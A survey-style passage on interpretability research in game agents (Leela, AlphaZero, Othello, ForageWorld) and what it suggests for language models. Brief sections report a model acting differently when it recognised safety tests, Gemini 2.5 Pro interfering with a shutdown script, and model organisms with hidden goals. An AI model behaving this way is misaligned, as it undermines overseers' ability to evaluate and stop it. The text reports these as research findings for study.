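Jenner and colleagues excluded puzzles that Leela got wrong. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied those puzzles in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*. They used the logit lens, which shows what move the network would choose if it stopped after a given layer. To apply it, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero, kept the steps that rescale the activations, and passed the result to the part of the network that produces the move.

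They then had these shortened networks play against each other and the full network. The table gives their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. A lead of 400 points means an expected score of about 91 per cent. The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.

| Last layer used | None (input only) | 5 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 993 | 1,082 | 1,356 | 1,670 | 2,268 |

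The full network is much stronger than the shortened networks, but it fails some puzzles that they solve. Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle "forgotten" if the network solves it at an earlier layer but gets it wrong at the output. Using the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. Some of the forgotten puzzles were checkmates in two.

Taking 15 earlier readings will sometimes turn up the right move by luck. To reduce this, Sandmann and colleagues kept a forgotten puzzle only if the full network gave more than 50 per cent probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones were on the board. They also found that 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles were still solved after the last attention step. In those cases, only the final feed-forward block, which processes each square separately, could have changed the answer.

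Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles and found similar patterns. The third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers. Removing the single entry in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5 in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. The probe predicted the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on the solved puzzles. Patching and ablation had somewhat smaller effects than on the solved puzzles, which they attribute to the correct move's lower probability at the start. Look-ahead therefore seems to work in both groups, though not necessarily equally well.

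It also does not show that look-ahead alone produced the correct answer in the earlier layers. Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move ranked first just before the final layer. When they removed the L12H12 entry, the correct move no longer ranked first in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles. In the rest, other parts of the network were enough to keep it first.

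### A preference for safe moves

In the forgotten set, 87.3 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice and most begin with a check or a capture, but in 68.3 per cent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Yet in 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's own value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose.

Sandmann and colleagues therefore suspected that the late layers favour safe moves. They measured each layer's preference for a concept c, such as king safety, with

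Σ π(m) [c(after m) − c(before m)],

where π(m) is the probability that the layer gives to move m, and the sum covers all legal moves. The result is the average change in the concept if the network chose its move from those probabilities. They took the concepts from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero. Early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while later layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and limiting the opponent's threats.

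To test whether this preference caused the mistakes, they steered the network against it. They calculated the change in activations that would most increase the preference for limiting the opponent's threats, then pushed layer 13 in the opposite direction. The push was large, half as long as the average activation vector, and it recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten set. They had chosen its strength on 10,000 separate puzzles, where it raised the share solved correctly from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

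This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but the edit probably does more than restore solutions that this preference had suppressed. In the separate collection, the edited network solved 519 puzzles that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It solved 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles and 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 240 of the 519 new solutions were to puzzles with no earlier solution to recover. Many puzzles reward a sacrifice, so making the network more aggressive would improve its score even without recovering earlier solutions. A test on ordinary positions where the safe move is correct would help to separate the two effects.

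Training taught Leela's policy to match the results of tree search, so Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles to check whether it favoured the quiet moves. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the correct move, so the training target would have been right. They think that positions like these probably never came up in training, and that the network applied a preference that is sensible in other positions. With enough search, the complete program also finds the correct moves.

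### Why an algorithm may not decide the move

Suppose, using invented numbers, that look-ahead adds 2 to the log odds of a winning sacrifice, and a later layer subtracts 3 because sacrifices usually lose. If the log odds would otherwise be 0, they end up at −1, a probability of 27 per cent. Removing the look-ahead lowers the log odds to −3 and the probability to 5 per cent. A probe would detect the future move, and an ablation would show that it affects the output, even though the intact network would usually play something else.

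The corridor example distinguished between information that is present and information that the agent uses. Leela complicates this, because an agent can use the result of a computation without acting on it. To predict the move, a researcher also has to know what else affects it and how strongly. An experiment limited to successes can't reveal this, because the agent always did what the algorithm recommended.

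The same problem could affect evidence of planning in Sokoban, where some of the network's channels mark where the boxes will go next. A researcher could collect levels that the agent fails and check whether its activations contain a correct plan. If they often do, knowing how the agent plans won't be enough to predict whether it solves a level, and failing a level will be weak evidence that it can't plan.

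### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

The concepts in the steering experiment came from a chess engine that people had programmed. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people might not already have. They had no labels to check the results against, so they tested whether chess grandmasters could learn from the concepts.

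They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the line that AlphaZero's search preferred and some worse lines from the same search. They then looked for a list of weights v that minimises

‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations in the good and bad lines. In other words, they wanted a direction, using as few activations as possible, along which the good line always scored at least as high as the bad one. As printed, a list of zeros would satisfy this perfectly, so the actual calculation must include some further condition that excludes it.

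This produced many candidates, and the researchers applied two filters:

- A concept had to be teachable to another network. They took an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in less than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the others. Of the candidates, 97.6 per cent failed at this stage.
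- A concept had to be new. The researchers checked whether they could reconstruct v more accurately from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed another 27.1 per cent of those that were left.

Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters. The novelty test is indirect because it compares positions that occur in games rather than what players know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

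Four grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. Afterwards they studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, without any explanation in words, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts come from the later journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

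| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. One successful concept was to provoke a small weakness that makes a sacrifice possible much later. In one example, White puts a bishop on g5 to tempt a black pawn to h6, then retreats the bishop to e3. One grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3, and so missed a later queen sacrifice that only works with the pawn on h6. That player found none of AlphaZero's four moves for this concept before studying the solutions, and two of four afterwards. Another concept, playing for space with less material, didn't seem to transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before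 the training but missed its move in a similar puzzle afterwards.

The journal version reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual calculation gives at least 0.3. The average gain is then less than three standard errors above zero rather than seven, which is still fairly good evidence that the players improved.

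It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. The researchers note that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. When the researchers taught the checkpoint, they compared the concept's positions with a random selection from AlphaZero's games, but didn't report a similar comparison for the grandmasters. A second group of players who studied solutions to unrelated positions would show how much of the gain depends on the particular concept.

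### Games with hidden information

Chess always shows the whole board, whereas many other tasks require an agent to remember what it can't see. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, studied this in ForageWorld, which they built from the survival game Craftax. The agent lives in a 96×96 world but sees only an area of 9×11 squares around itself. It has to find cows and water, avoid predators and sleep, and an episode can last thousands of steps. The reward at each step is

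0.1 × [1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy)],

where s is 1 if the level is above 5, 0 if it is exactly 5, and −1 if it is below. The researchers write that the reward is positive only when all four levels are high enough, but by this formula an agent with one low level still earns 0.3.

They trained model-free agents with a memory of 512 numbers. An agent typically first explored in widening loops, then took fairly direct routes back to food it had already found. In a statistical model of these choices, agents preferred places they had visited recently and avoided places where they had met more predators.

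Simmons-Edler and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the agent's past and future positions from its memory. The probes did better than chance for 50 to 100 steps into the past and future. The researchers interpret this as evidence of memory and planning.

However, the researchers also trained these agents to predict their position relative to their starting point at every step. Without this objective, the decoders did no better than chance, so the researchers had deliberately trained much of the relevant information into the agents. The decoding result therefore doesn't show that reward alone produces such a map, although the objective also helped the agents survive in large worlds.

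The predictions of future positions are also only suggestive of planning. The chance baseline was the average distance that the agent moves in the given time. A decoder might beat this baseline even if the agent has no plan, for example by learning that an agent near the edge of the world usually comes back towards the middle. A comparison with a decoder that receives only the agent's true position and recent movement would test this. Unlike Mini and colleagues in the maze, the researchers didn't edit the memory to see whether the agent would go somewhere else. There is also no known best route in ForageWorld to compare with a decoded plan, and the researchers couldn't record the exact positions of all the trees, rocks and lakes that an agent might use as landmarks.

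*Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* did edit its agent, which learns a simulator of its world and has a recurrent memory that it updates at every step. The researchers trained a mask that switches off most of the weights, and found small circuits that preserve full performance on the task. The smallest contained 0.16 per cent of the original weights. They also used the circuits to decide where to edit the agent, and achieved the intended change in behaviour 90 per cent of the time on average.

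These results show that a small part of the network is enough for the task, but not that the complete network normally relies on that part alone. The mask may also contribute to the performance, because choosing which weights to keep is a form of training. Applying the masks to undertrained versions of the agent improved their performance, so the masks must carry some information about how to do the task. Even when a circuit has very few weights, researchers still have to explain what it computes.

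Minecraft is harder still, because the agent sees a three-dimensional world through a stream of images. *Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) examines VPT, an OpenAI agent that learned mainly by imitating videos of people playing. Making a diamond pickaxe takes several minutes, but VPT's memory covers only about six seconds. During this task, it attended mostly to the last four frames and to a few earlier ones. This may help it stay on task, but attention alone isn't enough to tell what information it takes from those frames.

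Changing the game gave a clearer result. The agent attacked a villager in brown clothes who stood still under green leaves, as if he were a tree trunk. Jucys and colleagues describe this as goal misgeneralisation, but it could also be a recognition error, in which the agent is still seeking wood but mistakes the villager for a tree. The two explanations are hard to separate in Minecraft because changing the villager's clothes or position alters thousands of pixels at once.

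### Which findings recurred

The most consistent finding is that a network's activations can contain information about what the agent will do several steps later. Researchers have found this in Sokoban, chess and ForageWorld, although the ForageWorld result depended on the extra training objective. They have also repeatedly changed an agent's behaviour by editing a small part of its network, such as one attention entry in Leela or a few channels in the maze agent.

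Three of the networks also keep this information in similar places. The maze network marks the cheese at the corresponding place in a channel, the Sokoban network marks the paths of boxes in the same way, and Leela stores information about a move on the square where the piece will land. But all three networks preserve the layout of the board from layer to layer, which makes it convenient to store information this way. The ForageWorld agent's memory is a plain list of numbers, and researchers could read the position from it only when they had trained the agent to predict it. The similarity may therefore come from the design of the networks rather than from a general tendency of trained agents. Training a Sokoban agent whose memory has no grid would be an easy way to test this.

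The details of the mechanisms have been less consistent. The head L12H12 is important in some types of chess puzzle but not in others, even within the same network. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela, but ran their causal experiments on only one, which Cruz and Jenner and colleagues had already studied. A different random seed could change AlphaZero's preferred reply to the Ruy Lopez. In Leela, a different seed might put look-ahead in other heads, or make the network give less weight to safety and play the sacrifice.

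## What do small games show about large language models?

Researchers can take methods, mechanisms or general facts about training from a small game and test them on language models, but each needs its own evidence. In the maze experiments, the steering vectors are a method researchers can try on any network. The cheese channels are a mechanism, and a language model may contain nothing like them. The mouse's habit of heading for the corner may reflect a general fact about training, which could hold even for networks without such channels.

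### How language models differ from game agents

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, so it has already processed text about mazes, chess, keys and doors before it receives any rewards. In contrast, the maze agent began with random weights and learned everything it knew about mazes by playing.

Reward training then changes a network that already has many abilities. In one common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and answer i gets the score

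Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ the group's average reward and s the standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more probable. If every answer earns the same reward, there is nothing to prefer, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This kind of training therefore relies on the model already getting some answers right.

The mouse also chooses from a short list of moves, whereas a language-model agent writes text and may name a button that doesn't exist. The maze network keeps a grid from layer to layer, but a language model's activations belong to tokens, and information about one object may be spread over many tokens. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act and use that text as input, so part of the computation takes place in the text, and a probe at one token captures only one step of it.

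### The board inside an Othello network

Othello networks are a useful middle case because they learn to predict sequences, as language models do, but in a game with exact rules. Players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can change many squares.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) describes an eight-layer transformer trained on lists of moves from random legal games of Othello. The transformer never received the rules or a picture of the board, yet only about 0.01 per cent of its top predictions were illegal. The researchers then trained probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong, but probes with an extra layer got 1.7 per cent wrong. On a network with random weights,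 the probes with an extra layer got about 26 per cent wrong.

The researchers also edited the activations until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. The network's predictions then largely matched the legal moves on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. This is much better evidence than the probe results alone that the network uses its representation of the board.

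Linear probes do work well with the labels "mine" and "yours", as Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. A little algebra shows why the labels matter. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. A linear probe that reads these two numbers calculates

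am + bt + c,

and the result should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two black cases require a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to c > 0. The two white cases require a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0, which add up to c < 0. No weights satisfy both. A linear probe can therefore fail even when the network stores all the necessary information in a simple form.

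### A model of the board or a collection of rules?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model trained on Othello moves has a "world model". *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) examined how the network works out the state of the board and found many neurons that apply narrow rules to particular squares. For example, one rule treats B4 as empty if A4 has been played and B4 wasn't played before it.

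This is compatible with the earlier results, because Li and colleagues showed that the network represents the board and uses that representation, and the later analysis concerns how the network computes it. A person could keep track of a game with one general procedure, flipping every trapped line after each move, or with thousands of special cases. Either method would give the right board in ordinary games, but the special cases would be more likely to fail in unusual ones.

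Researchers can test for such failures without looking at activations. Two different orders of moves can lead to the same board, after which the same continuations are legal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) checked whether Othello networks treat such pairs alike. A network trained on random games almost always did, but one trained on championship games often didn't, although most of its predicted moves were legal. Whether a network learns a world model may therefore depend as much on the training data as on the type of network. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* also cites evidence that Othello networks track the board but don't generalise over its symmetries.

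The probing method carried over to language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) used linear probes to recover the locations of places and the dates of events from models trained on ordinary text. But no one can list the valid continuations of a sentence about Paris the way they can list the legal moves in a game, so it is much harder to check the effect of editing Paris's location in the activations.

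### From the cheese vector to safety tests

In 2023, some of the maze researchers also later steered the language model GPT-2, using differences between activations calculated the same way as the cheese vector.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 statement from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a more important use of steering vectors. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the measured rate was 0 per cent, because the model often recognised the tests and chose the most ethical action. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

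This result is harder to interpret than the maze result. Mini and colleagues could remove the real cheese and compare the mouse's behaviour with the steered mouse's, but Anthropic had no version of the same test that the model was certain to treat as real. Some of the 8 per cent could be a side effect of the edit, and Google DeepMind describes ruling this out as a core difficulty.

### Planning a rhyme

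There is much less evidence that the same mechanisms appear in game agents and language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", the line ended in "green".

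This resembles the chess experiments, where patching the square of a later move changed Leela's current move. In both cases, information about a later output affects an earlier one, so the rhyming example counts as look-ahead in the sense used for game agents.

But the resemblance is loose. The value of a chess move depends on the opponent's reply, and in Sokoban each push changes which later pushes are possible. A rhyme needs only a suitable last word and a sentence that leads to it. The mechanisms also look different, since the Sokoban network marks the paths of boxes on a grid, whereas Haiku activates features for whole words at a single token. The results support the general claim that training can produce look-ahead without anyone programming it, but they don't show that language models and game agents share a planning circuit.

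### A language model in a gridworld

A more direct approach is to make a language model play the small game. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B grids written as text, with one token per cell. The model received the whole grid and wrote out reasoning before choosing a move. The grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The researchers used ten grids for each combination of size and wall density, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

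A search program can find the best moves on these grids. The model chose a best move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids, 78.7 per cent on the largest, and 66.6 per cent on the most maze-like. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

In another version, a locked door blocked the way, and GPT-OSS always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests also collected keys it didn't need, but probably for a different reason, so similar behaviour is weak evidence of a shared cause. That agent had learned to collect keys through rewards in its game, whereas Arghal and colleagues suggest that GPT-OSS associates keys with progress because of its earlier training.

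The researchers then trained probes on activations from the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and from just after its reasoning. The map probe took the activations and the coordinates of one cell and predicted the cell's contents.

| What the probe predicts | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of a cell, non-linear probe | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move, two-layer decoder | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
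| Distance to the goal, non-linear probe | wrong by 3.16 steps on average | wrong by 2.67 steps on average |

The map was blurred, as the probe's best guesses for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from their true positions, but it also marked neighbouring cells. Arghal and colleagues conclude that reasoning shifts the activations from the layout of the grid towards the next move. As they note, the improvement for the next move is unsurprising, because the model has almost settled on one by then. For sequences of five or more moves, decoding worked better before the reasoning, but only 7.3 per cent of five-move predictions were entirely correct. Random guessing would get 0.1 per cent, but this baseline is easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line.

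A linear map probe reached only 39.1 per cent on 11×11 grids, compared with 75.7 per cent for the non-linear one. Arghal and colleagues take this to suggest that the model encodes the map non-linearly, but the probe's design could also explain it. The probe adds a cell's coordinates and the activations in one weighted sum, so the score for "agent" minus the score for "open" changes by the same amount at every step along a row. If the agent stands between two open cells, the difference on the middle cell is the average of the differences on either side, so it can't be positive if both of those are negative. The probe would have to get at least one of the three cells wrong, even if the network stored the agent's coordinates as two plain numbers. A separate probe for each cell, as in Othello, would avoid this. The study also lacks a comparison with an untrained network.

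The researchers used the decoded maps to test whether the model's wrong moves were consistent with its own representation of the grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. But of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent were right on the real grid, depending on the grid's size. The model apparently used information that the probe missed, so errors in a decoded map may come from the probe rather than the model.

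Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal on 7×7 grids and copied activations between the two versions, a method called patching. Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, though they tried only three layers. Patching every layer at once did change it, but doing this at the grid's tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. They acknowledge that it is still unclear whether the representations cause the behaviour.

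### Reward training on tic-tac-toe

Arghal and colleagues studied a finished model, while *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* follows three smaller ones, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights, through reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can find the best moves in all of them. The researchers trained the models with GRPO, rewarding legal or best moves and the correct answer format, and saved checkpoints every 300 steps.

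The trained models chose a best move in 27 to 76 per cent of positions. Without the training, but forced to use the same format, the models managed only 0.4 to 8 per cent. However, choosing legal moves at random would do better than that, so much of the gain may have come from learning to name a legal move. A fairer score is

(a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the model's accuracy and c the accuracy of random legal play. In positions with at least five legal moves, the best model had a = 0.636 and c = 0.392, for a score of 0.40. With one or two legal moves, it had a = 0.831 and c = 0.760, for a score of only 0.30.

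The researchers also trained linear probes on the activations at the end of the prompt. The table shows the probes' scores in a middle layer of the best model. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Property | Before reward training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stage of the game | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 0.686 | 0.684 |

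The language model played much better after reward training, but the strategic situation was no easier to read from it. In AlphaZero, many chess concepts did become readable during training. One likely reason for the difference is that AlphaZero started from random weights, while the language model had already learned from text. Researchers therefore can't assume that reward training creates concepts in language models as it does in self-play.

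The paper argues that training instead changed which information was most prominent in the activations. The researchers measured variation in the original activations and found that the turn became less prominent, while the stage of the game stayed about the same. A two-dimensional t-SNE projection also showed the turn becoming less prominent, but it showed the stage becoming far more prominent. However, t-SNE distorts distances.

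Patching, which copies activations from the model's processing of one board into its processing of another, helped to locate the model's choice of move. In 66 of 100 pairs of boards, patching layer 25 of 28 made the model choose the other board's best move. Activations from an unrelated board did this in only 12 cases, and patching layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. However, the activations may already contain the chosen move by layer 25, so the experiment doesn't explain how the model worked it out.

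The best model's accuracy also depended on the format of the board, falling from 73 to 44 per cent when a text drawing replaced a description in words. On boards that were rotations or reflections of each other, it chose corresponding moves only about 57 per cent of the time. The paper concludes that reward training taught the models to make better use of information already in the prompt, rather than to reason about strategy. This fits the evidence, but the probes read only the activations before the written reasoning began, and the paper acknowledges that the models may have worked out some of the strategy as they wrote.

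### The case against toy problems

Many interpretability researchers now doubt that small models deserve so much attention. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that work on a small network may apply directly to a large one if different networks tend to find the same solution to a task. Otherwise, researchers may be wasting substantial effort that should go into the models they actually care about. Its experiments gave mixed evidence. Small networks trained on the same mathematical task used solutions from one family, but the particular solutions varied between networks.

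*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns that methods developed on toy models may not generalise. Its co-authors include Nanda and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who worked on the Sokoban study, so the warning comes partly from within the field. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that most current methods are still limited to toy models or small fragments of larger ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* recommends working on problems that matter instead of choosing only toy examples and hoping that someone else will find a use for the methods.

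Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had worked towards reverse-engineering networks completely, but was disappointed with the progress. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about Google DeepMind's statement, Nanda (2025) explained why the team had moved to problems it could test on current models. This was a change of emphasis for Nanda, who had earlier recommended small games to newcomers. The team now starts with a "proxy task", a measurable problem on today's models that stands in for a longer-term safety goal.

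*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* allows work on toy models but holds it to a higher standard, because an artificial setting makes it too easy to study quirks that won't generalise. The team also prefers simple methods. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro interfered with a script that would shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning, without needing to examine its activations, and guessed that conflicting instructions had confused it. After they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

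One critic replied that the most important scientific discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

### Failures on live websites

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tested the same methods on a more realistic problem. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion weights, carry out tasks on live websites, and gave it a list of the actions available on each page. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6 per cent weren't on the list, and it often tried to use a search box that didn't exist.

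Before the model began to write, a linear probe could predict whether it would invent an action, with a score of 0.80 on the scale used for tic-tac-toe. Steering with a probe's weights corrected up to 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. If those rates held for all the actions, the share of invented ones would fall from 32.6 to about 10 per cent. However, an action counted as corrected if it was on the list of valid actions, whether or not it helped with the task. A simple program that rejected unlisted actions would also stop the model from carrying them out.

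The explanation for the invented actions was much less satisfactory. When the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a data format, to numbered text, the probe became much less accurate and steering lost much of its effect. Adjusting particular attention heads and layers corrected at most 8.9 per cent of the invented actions. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text produced no feature that clearly explained them.

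Making pairs of inputs for patching was also difficult. In the maze, Mini and colleagues could move the cheese without changing anything else. On the websites, valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried removing the action that the model had chosen, but the model then invented an action in only 38 per cent of cases. After one step, the two runs were no longer comparable. The source of the model's choice also varied. In about half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its history when the researchers corrupted the list.

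These results come from one fairly small model and one kind of failure. They still support the objection, because many of the game experiments depended on fixed rules, repeatable positions and matched pairs.

### What small cases can still do

Testing a method on a small game can expose its flaws before anyone spends much money on it. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues' probes beat their sparse autoencoders in board-game tests. Google DeepMind's team spent that year largely on autoencoders for language models, and later concluded that they are useful mainly for exploration. This agreement doesn't prove that board games predict how methods will perform on language models, but researchers need a good reason to trust a method on a language model if it failed on a game where they knew what it should find.

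Passing a test in a small game is less informative than failing one, because a probe that works in Othello may still depend on the format of a web page when used on a language model. Sharkey and colleagues also discuss tests on models whose correct explanation researchers know in advance, including "model organisms", which researchers deliberately train to have some problem. Google DeepMind gives the example of a language model with a hidden goal that other researchers then have to find. Such tests are a natural next step for a method that has passed in a game, because the correct explanation is still known and the models are closer to the systems that matter.

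Small networks also show how much a complete explanation has to include. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) contrasts the comprehensive analysis possible in small networks trained on mathematical tasks with the narrow investigations typical of research on large language models. In the corridor example, a complete explanation predicts the agent's move in all 20 situations, including those it never encountered in training. By that standard, the website study does not provide an explanation, though it has found a useful warning sign and a way to intervene.

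Results from Othello changed how researchers study language models. Google DeepMind cites the linear board representation as an example of something researchers might not otherwise have thought to look for. This example supports doing some work on small games more than it supports devoting a whole field to them.

### Questions that require the real agent

Results from small games cannot establish how often a current language-model agent invents actions, pursues the wrong goal or behaves differently during tests, because those rates depend on the agent's training, instructions and tools. Even in CoinRun, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly changed the outcome.

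A game also cannot show that an agent has no hidden goal. A researcher can try every position in the corridor, but cannot list every situation that an agent browsing the web might encounter, or every goal to probe for. Finding no hidden goal in a gridworld would leave almost all of those situations and goals untested.

Most game agents don't write out their reasoning, so results from them can't show whether an agent's text describes the computation behind its actions. Arghal and colleagues compared activations before and after written reasoning, but didn't test whether the text was accurate.

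Evidence of look-ahead in a game also doesn't show that an agent can follow a plan through hours of work. Leela's look-ahead covers a few moves, and Haiku's rhyme planning covers one line. A coding agent can write its plan in a file and read it again later. A probe might find no trace of the plan in between, but a researcher could read it in the file.

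## How simple can the game be, and what does realism cost?

A realistic game usually takes longer to train on than a simple one, so a group with limited hardware can train fewer agents and repeat fewer experiments. But a simple game may leave out what the researcher wants to study, and that loss is harder to measure than computing time.

### What an Atari experiment costs

Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020), in *Revisiting Rainbow*, estimated the cost of a well-known experiment on Atari games. Rainbow is an agent from 2018 that combines six improvements to an older one. Training it on one game takes about five days on a P100, a graphics card (GPU) made for data centres, and researchers commonly repeat each run at least five times. With 57 games, the total is

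57 games × 5 days × 5 runs = 1,425 days, or 34,200 GPU hours.

This leaves out the runs needed to tune the agent's settings and covers only one version of the agent. To find out what each improvement contributes, researchers have to train a version without it. Training six such versions the same way would bring the total to about 239,000 hours.

A P100 GPU cost about $6,000 at the time, roughly 20 times the average minimum monthly wage in South America. In Obando-Ceron and Castro's experience, the major conferences rarely accept a new training method without results on one of the large benchmarks, which shuts out people who can't afford to run them.

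"Revisiting Rainbow" repeated the Rainbow comparison on nine small tasks. Four were control tasks such as CartPole, each of which took less than two hours to train on an ordinary CPU. The other five were miniature Atari games from the MinAtar collection, which took 12 to 14 hours each on a P100 GPU. Training one version of the agent ten times per game took about 650 GPU hours on MinAtar, roughly a fiftieth of the time needed on Atari.

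As on Atari, the agent with all the improvements did best overall, but one improvement gave a different result when added alone. Predicting the full distribution of returns, instead of just the average, sometimes made the agent worse. Researchers who used only the small tasks would have been right about Rainbow as a whole but might have dropped a component that helps on Atari.

The small tasks also produced a finding that held up on Atari. On these tasks, the standard formula for measuring the agent's prediction errors did much worse than a simpler one, the mean squared error. Obando-Ceron and Castro then tested both on 60 Atari games, where mean squared error again did better when combined with a newer method of adjusting the weights. With the older method, the standard formula tended to do better.

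Cheap training also allows more repetition. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation s, the uncertainty in the average of n runs is

s / √n.

Ten runs of the control exercises were inconclusive, so Obando-Ceron and Castro did 100, which reduces the uncertainty by a factor of about 3.2. A hundred runs of each Atari game would take 684,000 GPU hours. They were comparing training methods and did not look inside the networks, but interpretability research also needs repeated runs, as the four AlphaZero runs with opposite opening preferences showed.

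Individuals can now run some Atari experiments at home. Norton (2026), an independent researcher, ran the experiments in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* on a Mac and a computer with a single RTX 5090, a gaming card. His runs lasted between 200 and 853 million frames. He could study only a few seeds for each game, and he describes one of his main patterns as only suggestive because it rests on three seeds.

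### Why ordinary simulators are slow

Usually, the agent's network runs on the GPU and the game runs on the computer's main processor, or CPU. At every step, the network chooses an action, and the CPU computes the result and sends the new observation back to the GPU. The CPU can run only a limited number of games at once, and the GPU spends much of its time waiting.

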